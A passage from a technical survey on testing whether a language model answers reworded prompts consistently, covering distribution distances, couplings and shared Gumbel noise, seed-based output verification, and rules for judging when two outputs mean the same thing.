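If the expected distance is 0.001 per token and the text has 500 tokens, the bound is 500 × 0.001 = 0.5. A bound of 0.5 would allow a recommendation to appear in 25% of replies to one wording and 75% of replies to the other. At 1,000 tokens the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits how much the replies can differ.

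The actual distance depends on where the differences lie. It can reach about 0.5 if half of all texts contain one position at which the two prompts lead to completely different tokens, and that position is equally likely to fall anywhere in the text. If y gives a probability of 0.001 at every position to some token that x never produces, the chance that at least one such token appears is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 0.39. If every token is a choice between two nearly equal options, one of which has a probability of 50% under x and 50.1% under y, the distance between whole texts is only about 0.02.

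### Two questions about R. A. Fisher

Exact equality almost never holds for a real model, since nearly any change to a prompt changes the scores slightly. For example, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and then a nearly identical question with dots in "R.A." From 168,700 answers to each, they estimated the probability of "yes" at 0.870 for the first and 0.948 for the second.

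They tested for equality with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the true probabilities were equal. It was close to zero, so the test rejected equality. As a control, the researchers also compared the first question with itself, and the gap between the results of the two comparisons grew with the number of samples. A test of exact equality will therefore reject almost any pair of paraphrases if the tester collects enough answers. Acharyya and colleagues call such results statistically but not operationally significant.

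The two questions may differ in more than the dots. In the body of the paper the second question ends "Was he great?", but in the caption of the figure that reports the numbers it ends "Was he a great man?" If the caption is right, some of the gap may come from the change in wording, which could reasonably lead the model to consider Fisher's character as well as his work.

The sampling settings may also have widened the gap. In their main experiment, Acharyya and colleagues used a temperature of 1.9 and told the model to answer only "yes" or "no". If they did the same here, the probabilities at temperature 1 would have been about 0.97 and 0.996, a gap of two percentage points instead of eight.

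### What each tolerance lets through

One way to deal with harmless differences is to allow distributions to differ by a stated amount. Researchers measure the difference in several ways. In this table, P and Q are the distributions for the two Fisher questions, and the logarithms are natural.

| Measure | Definition | Fisher questions | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | Half the sum of the differences between P(a) and Q(a) | 0.078 | 0 to 1 |
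| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Sum of P(a) × ln(P(a)/Q(a)) | 0.044, or 0.034 with P and Q swapped | 0 to infinity |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Average Kullback–Leibler divergence of P and Q from their midpoint | 0.009 | 0 to 0.69 |
| Largest probability ratio | Largest value of P(a)/Q(a) or Q(a)/P(a) | 2.5 | 1 to infinity |

A tolerance in total variation distance is the easiest to interpret. With a tolerance of 0.08, no event can be more than eight percentage points more likely with one wording than with the other, and the Fisher questions narrowly pass. But the measure gives equal weight to all changes of the same size. If a dangerous answer has a probability of 0.01% with one wording and 1% with the other, the distance is about 0.01, the same as when "yes" rises from 50% to 51%.

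Kullback–Leibler divergence is more sensitive to answers that are much rarer in one distribution than in the other. If an answer has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q, the divergence is infinite. This often happens with small samples, because an answer may by chance appear for one wording and not the other. The result also depends on which wording comes first.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between whole texts equals the sum of the expected divergences per token. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance to the square root of half the divergence. If each token is a choice between two options, and the two distributions give the first option probabilities of 50% and 50.1%, the divergence is about 0.000002 per token. Over 500 tokens that makes 0.001, so the total variation distance is at most about 0.022. Adding up the total variation distances for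 the same tokens only gives a limit of 0.5.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it is always finite, and it does not depend on the order of the wordings. It is convenient for averaging over many questions, but a rare new answer adds little to it. In the example of the dangerous answer, the divergence is only about 0.003.

A limit on probability ratios is the strictest about rare answers. It comes from differential privacy, a guarantee that a person's data have little effect on the published results of a study. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour give the definition as

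Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S]

for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one entry and any set S of possible results of the procedure A. For language models, the databases become two wordings of a question. The dangerous answer would fail a limit of 2 or even 50, because it is a hundred times likelier with one wording.

The same limit can allow large differences in the probabilities of common answers, as Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's example of an embarrassing survey question shows. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Otherwise they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is "yes" say "yes" three quarters of the time, and the others say it one quarter of the time. The ratio is 3, so the procedure is private with ε = ln 3. A consistency requirement with the same limit would accept a model that answered "yes"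 75% of the time to one wording and 25% to the other.

Allowing a tolerance also removes transitivity, a useful property of exact equality. If x has the same distribution as y, and y the same as z, then x has the same distribution as z. When distributions only have to be close, small differences can add up. In a chain of ten paraphrases, each may be within 0.05 of the next while the first and last differ by 0.45.

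### Using other rewordings as the standard

Another remedy, proposed by Acharyya and colleagues, is to ignore a change in the probability of "yes" if harmless rewordings cause changes of the same size. The user lists rewordings that should make no difference, then tests whether the new question's probability of "yes" falls within the range they produce. The default assumption is that it does, and statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis because it covers a set of values instead of a single one.

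The procedure samples some of the listed rewordings, runs each one through the model many times and records how often the answer is "yes". It does the same for the new question and finds the rewording with the closest rate. If the two rates differ by more than a threshold, the test classifies the new question as different. A preliminary round of sampling helps choose the threshold and divide a fixed number of calls between sampling more rewordings and collecting more answers to each.

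For the Fisher question, the list combined different forms of the name, such as "R.A. Fisher" and "Ronald A Fisher", with optional titles such as "Prof." Some versions used "worked as a" instead of "was a", or "biostatistician" instead of "statistician". Every version ended with "Was he a great man?" The researchers collected about 24 million answers, which took around 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost about $200.

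The test worked roughly as intended. It seldom rejected the version with dots in "R.A." and could detect the changes from "statistician" to "geneticist" and to "eugenicist", the second more easily. The researchers' guarantee against false alarms held only for budgets of at least 2 million calls. Their theory also assumes that the rewordings' probabilities are spread evenly across a range, but the probabilities they measured weren't.

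The range can be wide enough for the test to miss large effects of phrasing. In one run, the estimated range for harmless rewordings was 0.898 to 1 and the threshold was 0.085. A question with a "yes" rate of 0.82 could have passed, and one that always got "yes" would have passed even if its phrasing alone had made the model certain.

The method also works only for yes/no answers so far. Acharyya and colleagues tried testing for exact equality on longer replies by asking a small Gemma model to describe why R.A. Fisher was a great statistician. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and tested whether the embeddings from two versions of the prompt had the same distribution. The test rejected equality undesirably often when the prompts differed only in the dots in "R.A."

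The main weakness is that the user has to choose the list. Acharyya and colleagues decided that a biostatistician was close enough to a statistician but a geneticist was not, and others might draw the line elsewhere. Adding a rewording can only widen the range of acceptable answers. If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time to one paraphrase and 40% of the time to another, and the user lists both as harmless, the test accepts any rate in between. So the method can show that a new question gets unusual answers compared with those on the list, but not that the model treats the listed questions consistently.

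## How the two requirements are related

How often answers to two wordings match depends on both the output distributions and how they are sampled, while distributional equality depends only on the distributions. The two requirements can therefore conflict, but they also have an exact connection.

The two Fisher questions can serve as a running example. Let x be the question about "RA Fisher" and y the one about "R.A. Fisher". Acharyya and colleagues estimate that x gets "yes" with probability 0.870 and y with probability 0.948.

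### Equal distributions, different answers

The formula for the agreement probability of yes/no answers extends to any number of answers. If the model gives answer i with probability pᵢ when the prompt is x and qᵢ when it is y, the agreement probability A for independent samples is a sum over all possible answers:

A = Σ pᵢqᵢ

For the Fisher questions, A = 0.870 × 0.948 + 0.130 × 0.052 = 0.832.

This sum can't exceed the largest probability in either distribution. Let M be the largest of the qᵢ. Replacing every qᵢ with M can't lower the sum, and Σ pᵢM = M because the pᵢ add up to one. So A is at most M, and the same argument works with x and y swapped. Answers to the Fisher questions therefore can't match more than 87.0% of the time under independent sampling, however certain the model is about y.

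If a model picks a fair random number from 1 to 100 under both wordings, each answer has a probability of 1%. The two distributions are identical, so the model meets distributional equality, but sampled answers match only 1% of the time, so it fails almost any agreement requirement.

The limit also implies that if answers match 95% of the time, some answer must have a probability of at least 95% under x, and some answer must have at least 95% under y. These must be the same answer, because if they were different, a match could occur only when at least one prompt got a less likely answer, which happens at most 10% of the time. A model with 95% agreement must therefore give one particular answer at least 95% of the time under either wording, which reduces variety where several answers are good.

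### Frequent matches force the distributions together

Let X be the answer sampled for x and Y the answer sampled for y. If X and Y match with probability at least 1 − ε, the total variation distance between their distributions is at most ε.

1. Take any set S of answers. Whenever X is in S, either Y is also in S or the two answers differ.
2. So P(X in S) ≤ P(Y in S) + P(X ≠ Y).
3. The probabilities that the two prompts give to S therefore differ by at most P(X ≠ Y), since the same argument works with X and Y swapped.
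4. This is true of every set S, and the total variation distance is the largest such difference, so it is at most P(X ≠ Y), which is at most ε.

For the Fisher questions, independent answers differ 16.8% of the time, and the total variation distance is 0.078, well below the limit of 0.168. The mismatch rate and the distance can also be equal. If y always got "yes" and x got it 92.2% of the time, both would be 0.078, so no tighter limit holds in general.

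The converse is false. In the example with 100 equally likely answers, the distance is zero but the mismatch rate is 99%. Trace-pair agreement is therefore the stricter requirement at the same ε. A model that passes a test for 95% agreement also meets a total variation tolerance of 0.05, but a model that fails the test may still have identical distributions.

### The best way to pair two distributions

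That proof holds for any coupling of X and Y, not only when they are independent. A coupling is a way of sampling jointly from two distributions that leaves each one unchanged. Hsu (2017), in *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning*, illustrates this with two fair coins. The coins can be tossed separately, or one can be tossed and the other given the same result or the opposite one. Each coin lands heads half the time in all three cases, but the results match half the time in the first, always in the second and never in the third.

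The Fisher questions also allow many couplings. This table compares independent sampling with the couplings that produce the most and the fewest matches.

| Coupling | Both "yes" | x "yes", y "no" | x "no", y "yes" | Both "no" | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.825 | 0.045 | 0.123 | 0.007 | 0.832 |
| Most matches | 0.870 | 0 | 0.078 | 0.052 | 0.922 |
| Fewest matches | 0.818 | 0.052 | 0.130 | 0 | 0.818 |

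In every row, the probability of "yes" is 0.870 for x and 0.948 for y, so the answers to x alone, or to y alone, are not enough to identify which coupling produced them.

No coupling can match more often than 1 minus the total variation distance, by the proof above, and one coupling always reaches that limit. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, describe the standard procedure:

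1. Sample an answer i to x.
2. If i is at least as probable under y as under x, use it for y too.
3. If i is less probable under y, use it for y with probability qᵢ/pᵢ.
4. Otherwise, draw a new answer for y from those that are more probable under y than under x, in proportion to the excess qᵢ − pᵢ.

For the Fisher questions, a "yes" to x always becomes a "yes" to y. A "no" to x stays "no" with probability 0.052/0.130 = 0.4 and otherwise becomes "yes". The probability of "yes" for y is then 0.870 + 0.130 × 0.6 = 0.948, as required.

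The procedure works for any two distributions. An answer that is less probable under y than under x reaches y only through step 3, with probability pᵢ × qᵢ/pᵢ = qᵢ. An answer that is more probable under y reaches it with probability pᵢ in step 2, and step 4 adds the remaining qᵢ − pᵢ. Both distributions sum to one, so the total excess of x over y on some answers equals the total excess of y over x on the others. This total is the total variation distance (TV), and it is also the probability of reaching step 4, the only step in which the two answers differ. They therefore match with probability exactly 1 − TV, which is 0.922 here.

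Speculative decoding, a technique for making language models faster, uses this procedure on tokens. A small, fast model drafts a token, and the software keeps or replaces it according to the large model's probabilities. The resulting text follows the large model's distribution exactly, and the software keeps more drafts when the two models' probabilities are closer.

If the total variation distance is zero, the best coupling always matches. Conversely, if some coupling always matches, then X is a given answer exactly when Y is, so each answer has the same probability under both prompts. Two distributions are therefore equal if and only if some coupling of them always agrees, which Hsu proves in the same way. This puts all the requirements in the same terms:

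| Requirement | Condition on couplings |
|---|---|
| Strict trace-pair agreement | Answers always match under every coupling |
| Probabilistic trace-pair agreement | Answers match with probability at least 1 − ε under independent sampling |
| Distributional equality | Answers always match under some coupling |
| Equality within a total variation distance of ε | Answers match with probability at least 1 − ε under some coupling |

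The strict form belongs in the first row because independent sampling can pair any possible answer to x with any possible answer to y. If the answers always match under independent sampling, then every possible pair matches, so the answers also match under any other coupling.

### Strassen's theorem and proofs by coupling

A tester may count two outputs as a match even if they aren't equal. Suppose a model rates an essay from 1 to 5, and two ratings match if they differ by at most one point. If wording x always gets 3 and wording y gets 2 or 4 with equal probability, the distributions don't overlap, but every rating from x matches every rating from y.

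A theorem Strassen proved in 1965 gives the exact condition for such cases. A coupling that produces only acceptable pairs exists if and only if, for every set S of answers to x, the probability of S is no greater than the probability that y gets an answer acceptable alongside some member of S. For example, suppose a rating of 1 for x is acceptable only alongside a rating of 1 or 2 for y. If x gets a 1 with probability 0.3 and y gets a 1 or 2 with probability 0.2, then at least a tenth of all pairs are unacceptable under any coupling.

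One half of the theorem is easy, because if a coupling contains only acceptable pairs, every answer in S has an acceptable partner. The other half is harder, but Hsu notes that it has an elementary proof for discrete distributions. The proof treats probability as water flowing through pipes that connect each answer to x with the acceptable answers to y. If no set of pipes is a bottleneck, all the water can get through, and the flow in each pipe is the probability of the pair it connects.

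Computer scientists use couplings to prove facts about pairs of random programs. In 2009 Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella-Béguelin proposed a logic for proofs in cryptography called pRHL, short for probabilistic relational Hoare logic. A statement in pRHL has the form

c₁ ∼ c₂ : Ψ ⇒ Φ

where c₁ and c₂ are programs. It means that if the starting states satisfy Ψ, the programs' final states have a coupling in which every pair satisfies Φ. Barthe, Espitau and colleagues (2015), in *Relational reasoning via probabilistic coupling*, showed that a proof in this logic amounts to the construction of a coupling. When both programs sample a random value, the person writing the proof chooses how to pair the values, for example by making two coin flips equal or opposite. The rest of the proof contains no probabilities. If Φ is "the outputs are equal", the proof establishes that the two output distributions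 are equal.

The opening example has two walkers on a number line, an even distance apart, who repeatedly move one step left or right at random. In the proof, the second walker mirrors the first until they meet, then copies it. Their positions can differ only if they haven't met, so the total variation distance between the distributions of their positions is at most the probability that they haven't met. If they start two steps apart, they meet when the first walker has moved a net one step towards the second's starting point. The probability that they haven't met therefore depends only on the first walker's moves, and is about 0.08 after 100 steps.

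For a language model, the two starting points would be two wordings of a prompt. The analogy fails once the walkers meet, because from then on they have identical prospects. Two runs that have written the same ten words may still differ at the eleventh, since the model still has a differently worded prompt in its context in each run.

The method also extends to limits on probability ratios. *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) uses approximate couplings to prove that no event becomes more than a certain number of times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. "No" is 2.5 times as likely for x as for y, so the Fisher questions fail a limit of 2 with no allowance. They pass if δ is at least 0.130 − 2 × 0.052 = 0.026. If the limit is 1, the smallest δ that passes is the total variation distance.

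### Correcting for self-agreement

Testers often have only match rates. They can still separate the effect of the wording from that of chance if they also sample each wording twice. The self-agreement of x is the probability that two independent answers to x match, which is Σ pᵢ². For y it is Σ qᵢ².

Each squared difference (pᵢ − qᵢ)² equals pᵢ² + qᵢ² − 2pᵢqᵢ. Adding these up over all answers gives

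Σ pᵢ² + Σ qᵢ² − 2A = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The left side consists only of match rates, and the right side is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. A tester who can only judge whether two answers match can therefore measure a distance between the distributions without recording which answers occurred. Kernel tests, which compare samples by degree of similarity, build on the same relation.

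For the Fisher questions, the self-agreements are 0.870² + 0.130² = 0.7738 for x and 0.948² + 0.052² = 0.9014 for y. The corrected difference is 0.7738 + 0.9014 − 2 × 0.8315 = 0.0122. This equals 2 × 0.078², because the probabilities of "yes" and "no" each differ by 0.078 between x and y.

An answer to x matches an answer to y more often (83.2%) than it matches another answer to x (77.4%). This is only because the model is more certain about y, to which it nearly always answers "yes". A tester who compared these two rates might wrongly conclude that rewording made no difference, or even that it made the model more consistent.

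Agreement between the two wordings should be compared with the average of their self-agreements, 83.8%. It never exceeds this average, because the difference is half the sum of the squared differences between the two distributions' probabilities, and it equals the average only when the distributions are the same. The control in the metamorphic tests by Cho and colleagues repeated only the original input. A full control would also repeat the reworded input.

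The corrected difference also has a weakness, since it can be small even when the distributions are very different. If x gets each of 100 answers 1% of the time and y gets each of 100 other answers 1% of the time, the total variation distance is 1, but the corrected difference is only 0.01 + 0.01 − 0 = 0.02. Dividing it by the sum of the self-agreements helps, giving 1 here and 0.007 for the Fisher questions. Yes/no questions don't have this problem, because the total variation distance is exactly the square root of half the corrected difference.

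### Sharing the random numbers

Finding the best coupling requires knowing both distributions. A tester who controls the sampling software can run a simpler coupling just by using the same random numbers for both prompts.

Much of this software uses Gumbel-max sampling. At each step it draws a random number for every token from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), adds the token's log-probability to that number, and picks the token with the highest total. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) includes a proof that this picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it.

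Daliri and colleagues use an equivalent version that is easier to picture as a race. The software draws a number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each token, gives the token a finishing time of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ, and chooses the token with the shortest time. Likely tokens tend to finish early because their times are divided by a larger pᵢ. Two prompts share their randomness if the software uses the same uᵢ for both, and a token's finishing times then differ only because its probabilities do.

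The agreement formula follows from the race:

1. Let Eᵢ = −ln(uᵢ), which is the part of the finishing time that the prompts share.
2. Token j beats token i for x if Eᵢ > Eⱼ × pᵢ/pⱼ, and for y if Eᵢ > Eⱼ × qᵢ/qⱼ. It wins both races if Eᵢ exceeds Eⱼ times the larger ratio, for every other token i.
3. The probability that Eᵢ exceeds a number t is e^(−t). Multiplying these probabilities over all the other tokens and averaging over Eⱼ gives 1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ).
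4. Adding this up over every token j that both prompts can produce gives the agreement probability.

If we treat each answer to the Fisher questions as a single token, "yes" is sampled both times with probability 1/(1 + 0.130/0.870) = 0.870, and "no" with probability 1/(1 + 0.948/0.052) = 0.052. The answers therefore agree with probability 0.922, the highest possible. Shared Gumbel noise always achieves this maximum when there are only two possible answers.

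With more than two possible answers, sharing Gumbel noise between prompts can produce matching answers less often than the best coupling does. Suppose prompt x gets A or B with equal probability, and prompt y gets B or C with equal probability. Under the best coupling, the two answers match half the time. With shared Gumbel noise, they match only when B's noise value is higher than those of both A and C, which happens a third of the time.

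No other method that shares randomness but not distributions can do better on every problem of this kind. If we add a third prompt that gets A or C with equal probability, no answer is possible for all three prompts, so for any fixed random numbers at most one of the three pairs can match. Averaged over the random numbers, at least one pair must therefore match no more than a third of the time. Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues proved more generally, in *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (2016), that no method of this kind can guarantee agreement above (1 − TV)/(1 + TV). Daliri and colleagues showed that Gumbel sampling always achieves at least that much, and in their experiments with real next-token distributions it often came close to the best coupling.

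### After the first different token

For longer texts, the software draws new noise for each position and uses the same noise for both prompts. While the generated texts match, the two runs differ only in their prompts. Once a token differs, each run also continues from a different text, so the two runs' token probabilities usually move further apart.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) show this with a story in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote about a Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island and loses everything when she touches its treasure. The researchers changed the name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again with the same noise. The next sentence and the start of the one after it were identical. Then the stories diverged, and Maeve used the island's wish to bring back her lost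 love. With fresh noise, the new story diverged from the original within a few words.

The researchers then changed one token in each of 4,000 outputs and regenerated the text after it. Reusing the noise made the new text more similar to the original for both models they tested. They point out that restarting the software with the same seed isn't enough if the inputs differ in length, so they saved the state of the random number generator at each step. The same problem applies to paraphrases, which usually differ in length.

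Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the text. One edit was meant to make the model place the Louvre in Rome rather than Paris. They sampled continuations of Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the museum and worked out what noise could have produced them. They then used that noise to generate each continuation again from the edited model. The new versions typically differed from the originals by 10% to 15% in edit distance, which measures how many changes it takes to turn one text into another. The researchers attribute this drift to small differences between tokens that accumulate quickly.

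Small differences at each token accumulate, so texts sampled with shared noise can often differ even when their distributions are close. In the earlier example of 500-token texts, where one of two options at each position has a probability of 50% under x and 50.1% under y, the distance between the distributions of whole texts is only about 0.02, so a coupling exists in which the texts match 98% of the time. Shared noise is the best coupling for each token, producing the same one 99.9% of the time, but the whole texts then match with a probability of only 0.999^500, or 61%.

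A tester can still use the mismatch rate as an upper bound, because under any coupling it is at least as large as the total variation distance. If the final answers differ in 3% of a large number of runs with shared noise, the distance between the answer distributions is at most about 0.03. A mismatch rate of 40% wouldn't prove that the distributions are far apart, since another coupling might give a lower rate.

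### Comparing models with equal luck

Shared noise also makes comparisons more precise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare models that answer the same prompt. The same reasoning applies to one model with two prompts, because it uses only the output probabilities.

Suppose a tester wants to estimate how much more often y gets "yes" than x. The average difference over many pairs is 0.078 under any coupling, but the variance of the difference for a single pair depends on the coupling. With independent answers, it is 0.870 × 0.130 + 0.948 × 0.052 = 0.162. With shared noise, y sometimes gets "yes" when x gets "no", but never the reverse, so the variance falls to 0.078 × 0.922 = 0.072. The tester then needs about 56% fewer pairs for the same precision.

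Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about college computer science. At one level of precision, shared noise reduced the number of samples needed by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones, whose scores were hardly correlated even with the same noise.

The coupling matters more when the score counts which model wins each pair. Suppose two models give the better of two answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5. With independent sampling, the weaker model wins 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the comparisons and the stronger one wins 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. With shared noise, the weaker model never wins and the stronger one wins 10%. The gap is 10 percentage points in both cases, but averaging over several models and prompts can produce different rankings under the two sampling methods.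 In the researchers' constructed example with three models and two prompts, the model that comes last under independent sampling comes first under shared noise.

They found a milder version of this in practice when GPT-4o judged answers to 500 open-ended questions. Under independent sampling, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first. With shared noise, more of their answers tied with each other, and the original ranked first alone. The researchers argue that the usual rankings may partly reflect luck.

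### Does the result depend on the coupling?

One objection is that the result can depend on which coupling someone chooses. In the earlier example, x gets A or B and y gets B or C, each with equal probability. Independent answers match a quarter of the time, answers sampled with shared Gumbel noise match a third of the time, and answers under the best coupling match half the time. Another standard sampler, the inverse probability transform, divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per answer, each as long as that answer's probability, and picks the answer whose segment contains a random point. If both prompts use the same point, the answers never match, because x gets A when y gets B, and x gets B when y gets C.

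Agreement can even depend on how the answers are labelled. Suppose x offers "A. yes, B. no" and y offers "A. no, B. yes", with the same probabilities of "yes" as the Fisher questions. Shared Gumbel noise then favours the same letter rather than the same answer, and agreement falls from 0.922 to 0.818, the lowest possible rate for these probabilities.

No amount of output can show which coupling is correct, because many mechanisms produce the same output distribution but imply different answers about what the model would have written otherwise. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues both acknowledge this. Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise as simple and cite as precedent Thurstone's 1927 model of choice, in which people compare options by noisy impressions. Precedent seems a weak reason to prefer a coupling. Chatzi and colleagues argue that Gumbel-max sampling has a desirable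 stability, in that a token that was sampled would still have been sampled if its relative odds had been higher. They also cite Haugh and Singal, who argue that whether this stability is appropriate depends on the application.

When we use a coupling to prove a claim about distributional equality, we can choose whichever coupling makes the proof easiest, because the claim itself doesn't depend on any coupling, as Hsu emphasizes. A coupling with few mismatches proves that the distributions are close. If we choose a bad one, the proof fails, but the claim may still be true. Similarly, the average difference between two models' scores is the same under any coupling.

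The choice does affect trace-pair agreement, but the intended use usually determines which choice is right. Two people who ask differently worded questions normally get separate random numbers, so independent sampling describes what they see, and their answers to the Fisher questions match 83.2% of the time. The 92.2% figure measures how close the distributions are and should not be reported as the agreement rate users experience. The objection is still strong for rankings by wins and for claims about what the model would have written, unless the sampler is known.

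### Checking outputs against a shared seed

If a provider's sampler is public, anyone who shares its random noise can repeat the calculation that generated its text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check whether a company is serving the language model it advertises, with the right settings. The provider and the verifier use the same prompt, not paraphrases, so any difference between their results must come from the computation.

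The provider generates a text using a known seed. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole text into a trusted copy of the model, recreates the Gumbel noise and works out which token should have been chosen at each position. If the provider's token is different, the score is the gap between the two tokens' totals (logit plus noise). Averaging these scores over many tokens separates harmless rounding differences between computers from real faults.

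Over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. With about 300 tokens, the method could distinguish the full model almost perfectly from a version compressed to four bits per parameter. Subtler faults took thousands of tokens to detect, and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to detect in one model when the provider and verifier used different types of chip.

Karvonen and colleagues contrast checking tokens against the seed with testing only whether the outputs fit the right distribution. One test of the second kind measures how improbable the tokens are on average under the trusted model. A dishonest provider could serve a compressed model and adjust the temperature until that average looked right, and the test then did little better than guessing. The seed check still worked, because a token has to be the one that the noise selects, not merely a plausible one.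 However, the verifier needs the model's weights, the sampling code and the seed, so outsiders can't use this method to check closed models.

A tester with the same access could adapt the method to paraphrases by placing responses to x after y, as when estimating the bound that sums next-token distances, and counting the positions where the same noise would have selected a different token. Because the text is fixed, a different token at one position doesn't affect the comparison at later positions. The average count is at least as large as that bound, so it is also an upper bound on the distance between whole texts, with the same weakness for long replies.

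## Deciding when two outputs say the same thing

The trampoline question needs only a "yes" or "no", but most outputs are harder to compare. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, give the example of "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite", which have no words in common. Trace-pair agreement needs only a rule for whether two outputs match. For distributional equality, the rule must also sort all outputs into meaning classes (groups of outputs that count as the same answer), which some popular rules can't do.

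### The rules in use

The simplest rule accepts two outputs only if they match character for character. It misses most pairs that mean the same thing. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of "the FBI", "F.B.I." and the agency's full name. Looser rules that count shared words find more matches but also accept contradictions, since "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Madrid" differ in one word out of six. Even identical outputs can mean opposite things if only one of the questions they answer contains a "not".

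One method uses a program to extract the final answer from each output and compares only those answers. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) treats multiple-choice outputs as the same if they choose the same option, and math outputs as the same if their results are mathematically equal, even if the reasoning differs. This works well when answers have a known form, but the program can miss an answer that the model phrases in an unexpected way. Raj and colleagues instead have the model shorten each long answer to one or two words, which can remove important qualifications.

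**Mutual entailment.** One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) give a small classifier the question and both outputs, and count the outputs as matching if each entails the other. The classifier needs the question because "Paris." alone entails nothing about France. The researchers labeled 300 outputs by hand and found the rule 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

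The classifiers' typical mistake is to treat answers as different in meaning when they differ only in length or detail. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other. For example, one answer might be "It is Paris." and the other a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The classifiers gave these pairs an average score of only 0.29 out of 1. This doesn't contradict the earlier accuracy figures, because Hoche and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs.

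**Embedding similarity.** Software turns each output into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. The outputs match if the similarity is above a threshold. This rule tends to match outputs that say different things. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers, the altered answers had an average similarity of 0.91 to the originals, so a threshold loose enough to accept ordinary paraphrases would probably accept many contradictions too.

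The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of measure. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared automatic grades with human ones. On one set of trivia questions, ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, agreed well with the human grades at a threshold of 0.1 but only moderately at 0.3, the value Kuhn and colleagues had used to grade answers.

**A model as judge.** A language model receives the question and both outputs in a prompt and decides whether the outputs mean the same thing. A good judge handles "F.B.I." correctly, but judges can be too lenient or too strict. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models at grading solutions and found that 60% to 65% of the three best judges' mistakes were accepting wrong answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of legal answers was too strict. In 10.8% of cases it rejected an answer that human raters accepted, and in only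 0.9% it accepted one they rejected.

Sorting several outputs by meaning is harder. For *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts scored 100 lists of five responses by how much the responses agreed in meaning. The judge model's score matched theirs for 66 lists and was within one point for 91. A judge is also a language model, so its verdicts can depend on the wording of its instructions.

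Few researchers check their rules against human judgment. Ilia and Aziz found 61 papers on uncertainty in generated text that graded answers automatically, and only 14 of them checked those grades against human ones.

### Why a threshold gives no meaning classes

Consider three answers to the question about John's insurance:

- A: "John is covered."
- B: "John is covered if installing a trampoline is landscaping."
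- C: "John is not covered unless installing a trampoline is landscaping."

Suppose the similarity is 0.85 between A and B, 0.90 between B and C, and 0.60 between A and C. With a threshold of 0.8, A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. The rule isn't transitive, so it doesn't determine which answers belong in the same class.

This can change the result of a test for distributional equality. If wording x gets A 70% of the time and B 30%, while y gets A 70% of the time and C 30%, the total variation distance depends on where B goes:

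| Classes | Distribution for x | Distribution for y | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together, C alone | 100%, 0% | 70%, 30% | 0.3 |
| A alone, B and C together | 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% | 0 |
| All three together | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Trace-pair agreement doesn't have this problem. Independent outputs fail to match only if x gets A and y gets C, which happens 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time, so the agreement probability is 79%.

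However, the correction for self-agreement no longer works. Suppose A and C each match B but not each other, and x gets A or C with equal probability while y always gets B. Every output for x matches every output for y, so agreement is 100%. Two outputs for x match only half the time, so the average self-agreement is 75%. With proper meaning classes, agreement can never exceed this average. Here the corrected difference is 0.5 + 1 − 2 = −0.5, but a squared distance can't be negative. Some graded similarity scores avoid this problem, and kernel tests rely on them.

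Software often forces outputs into classes anyway. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), for example, the program compares each new answer with one representative of each existing class and starts a new class if none matches. With the similarity rule above, this procedure puts all three answers in one class if B comes first, but gives C its own class if A comes first.

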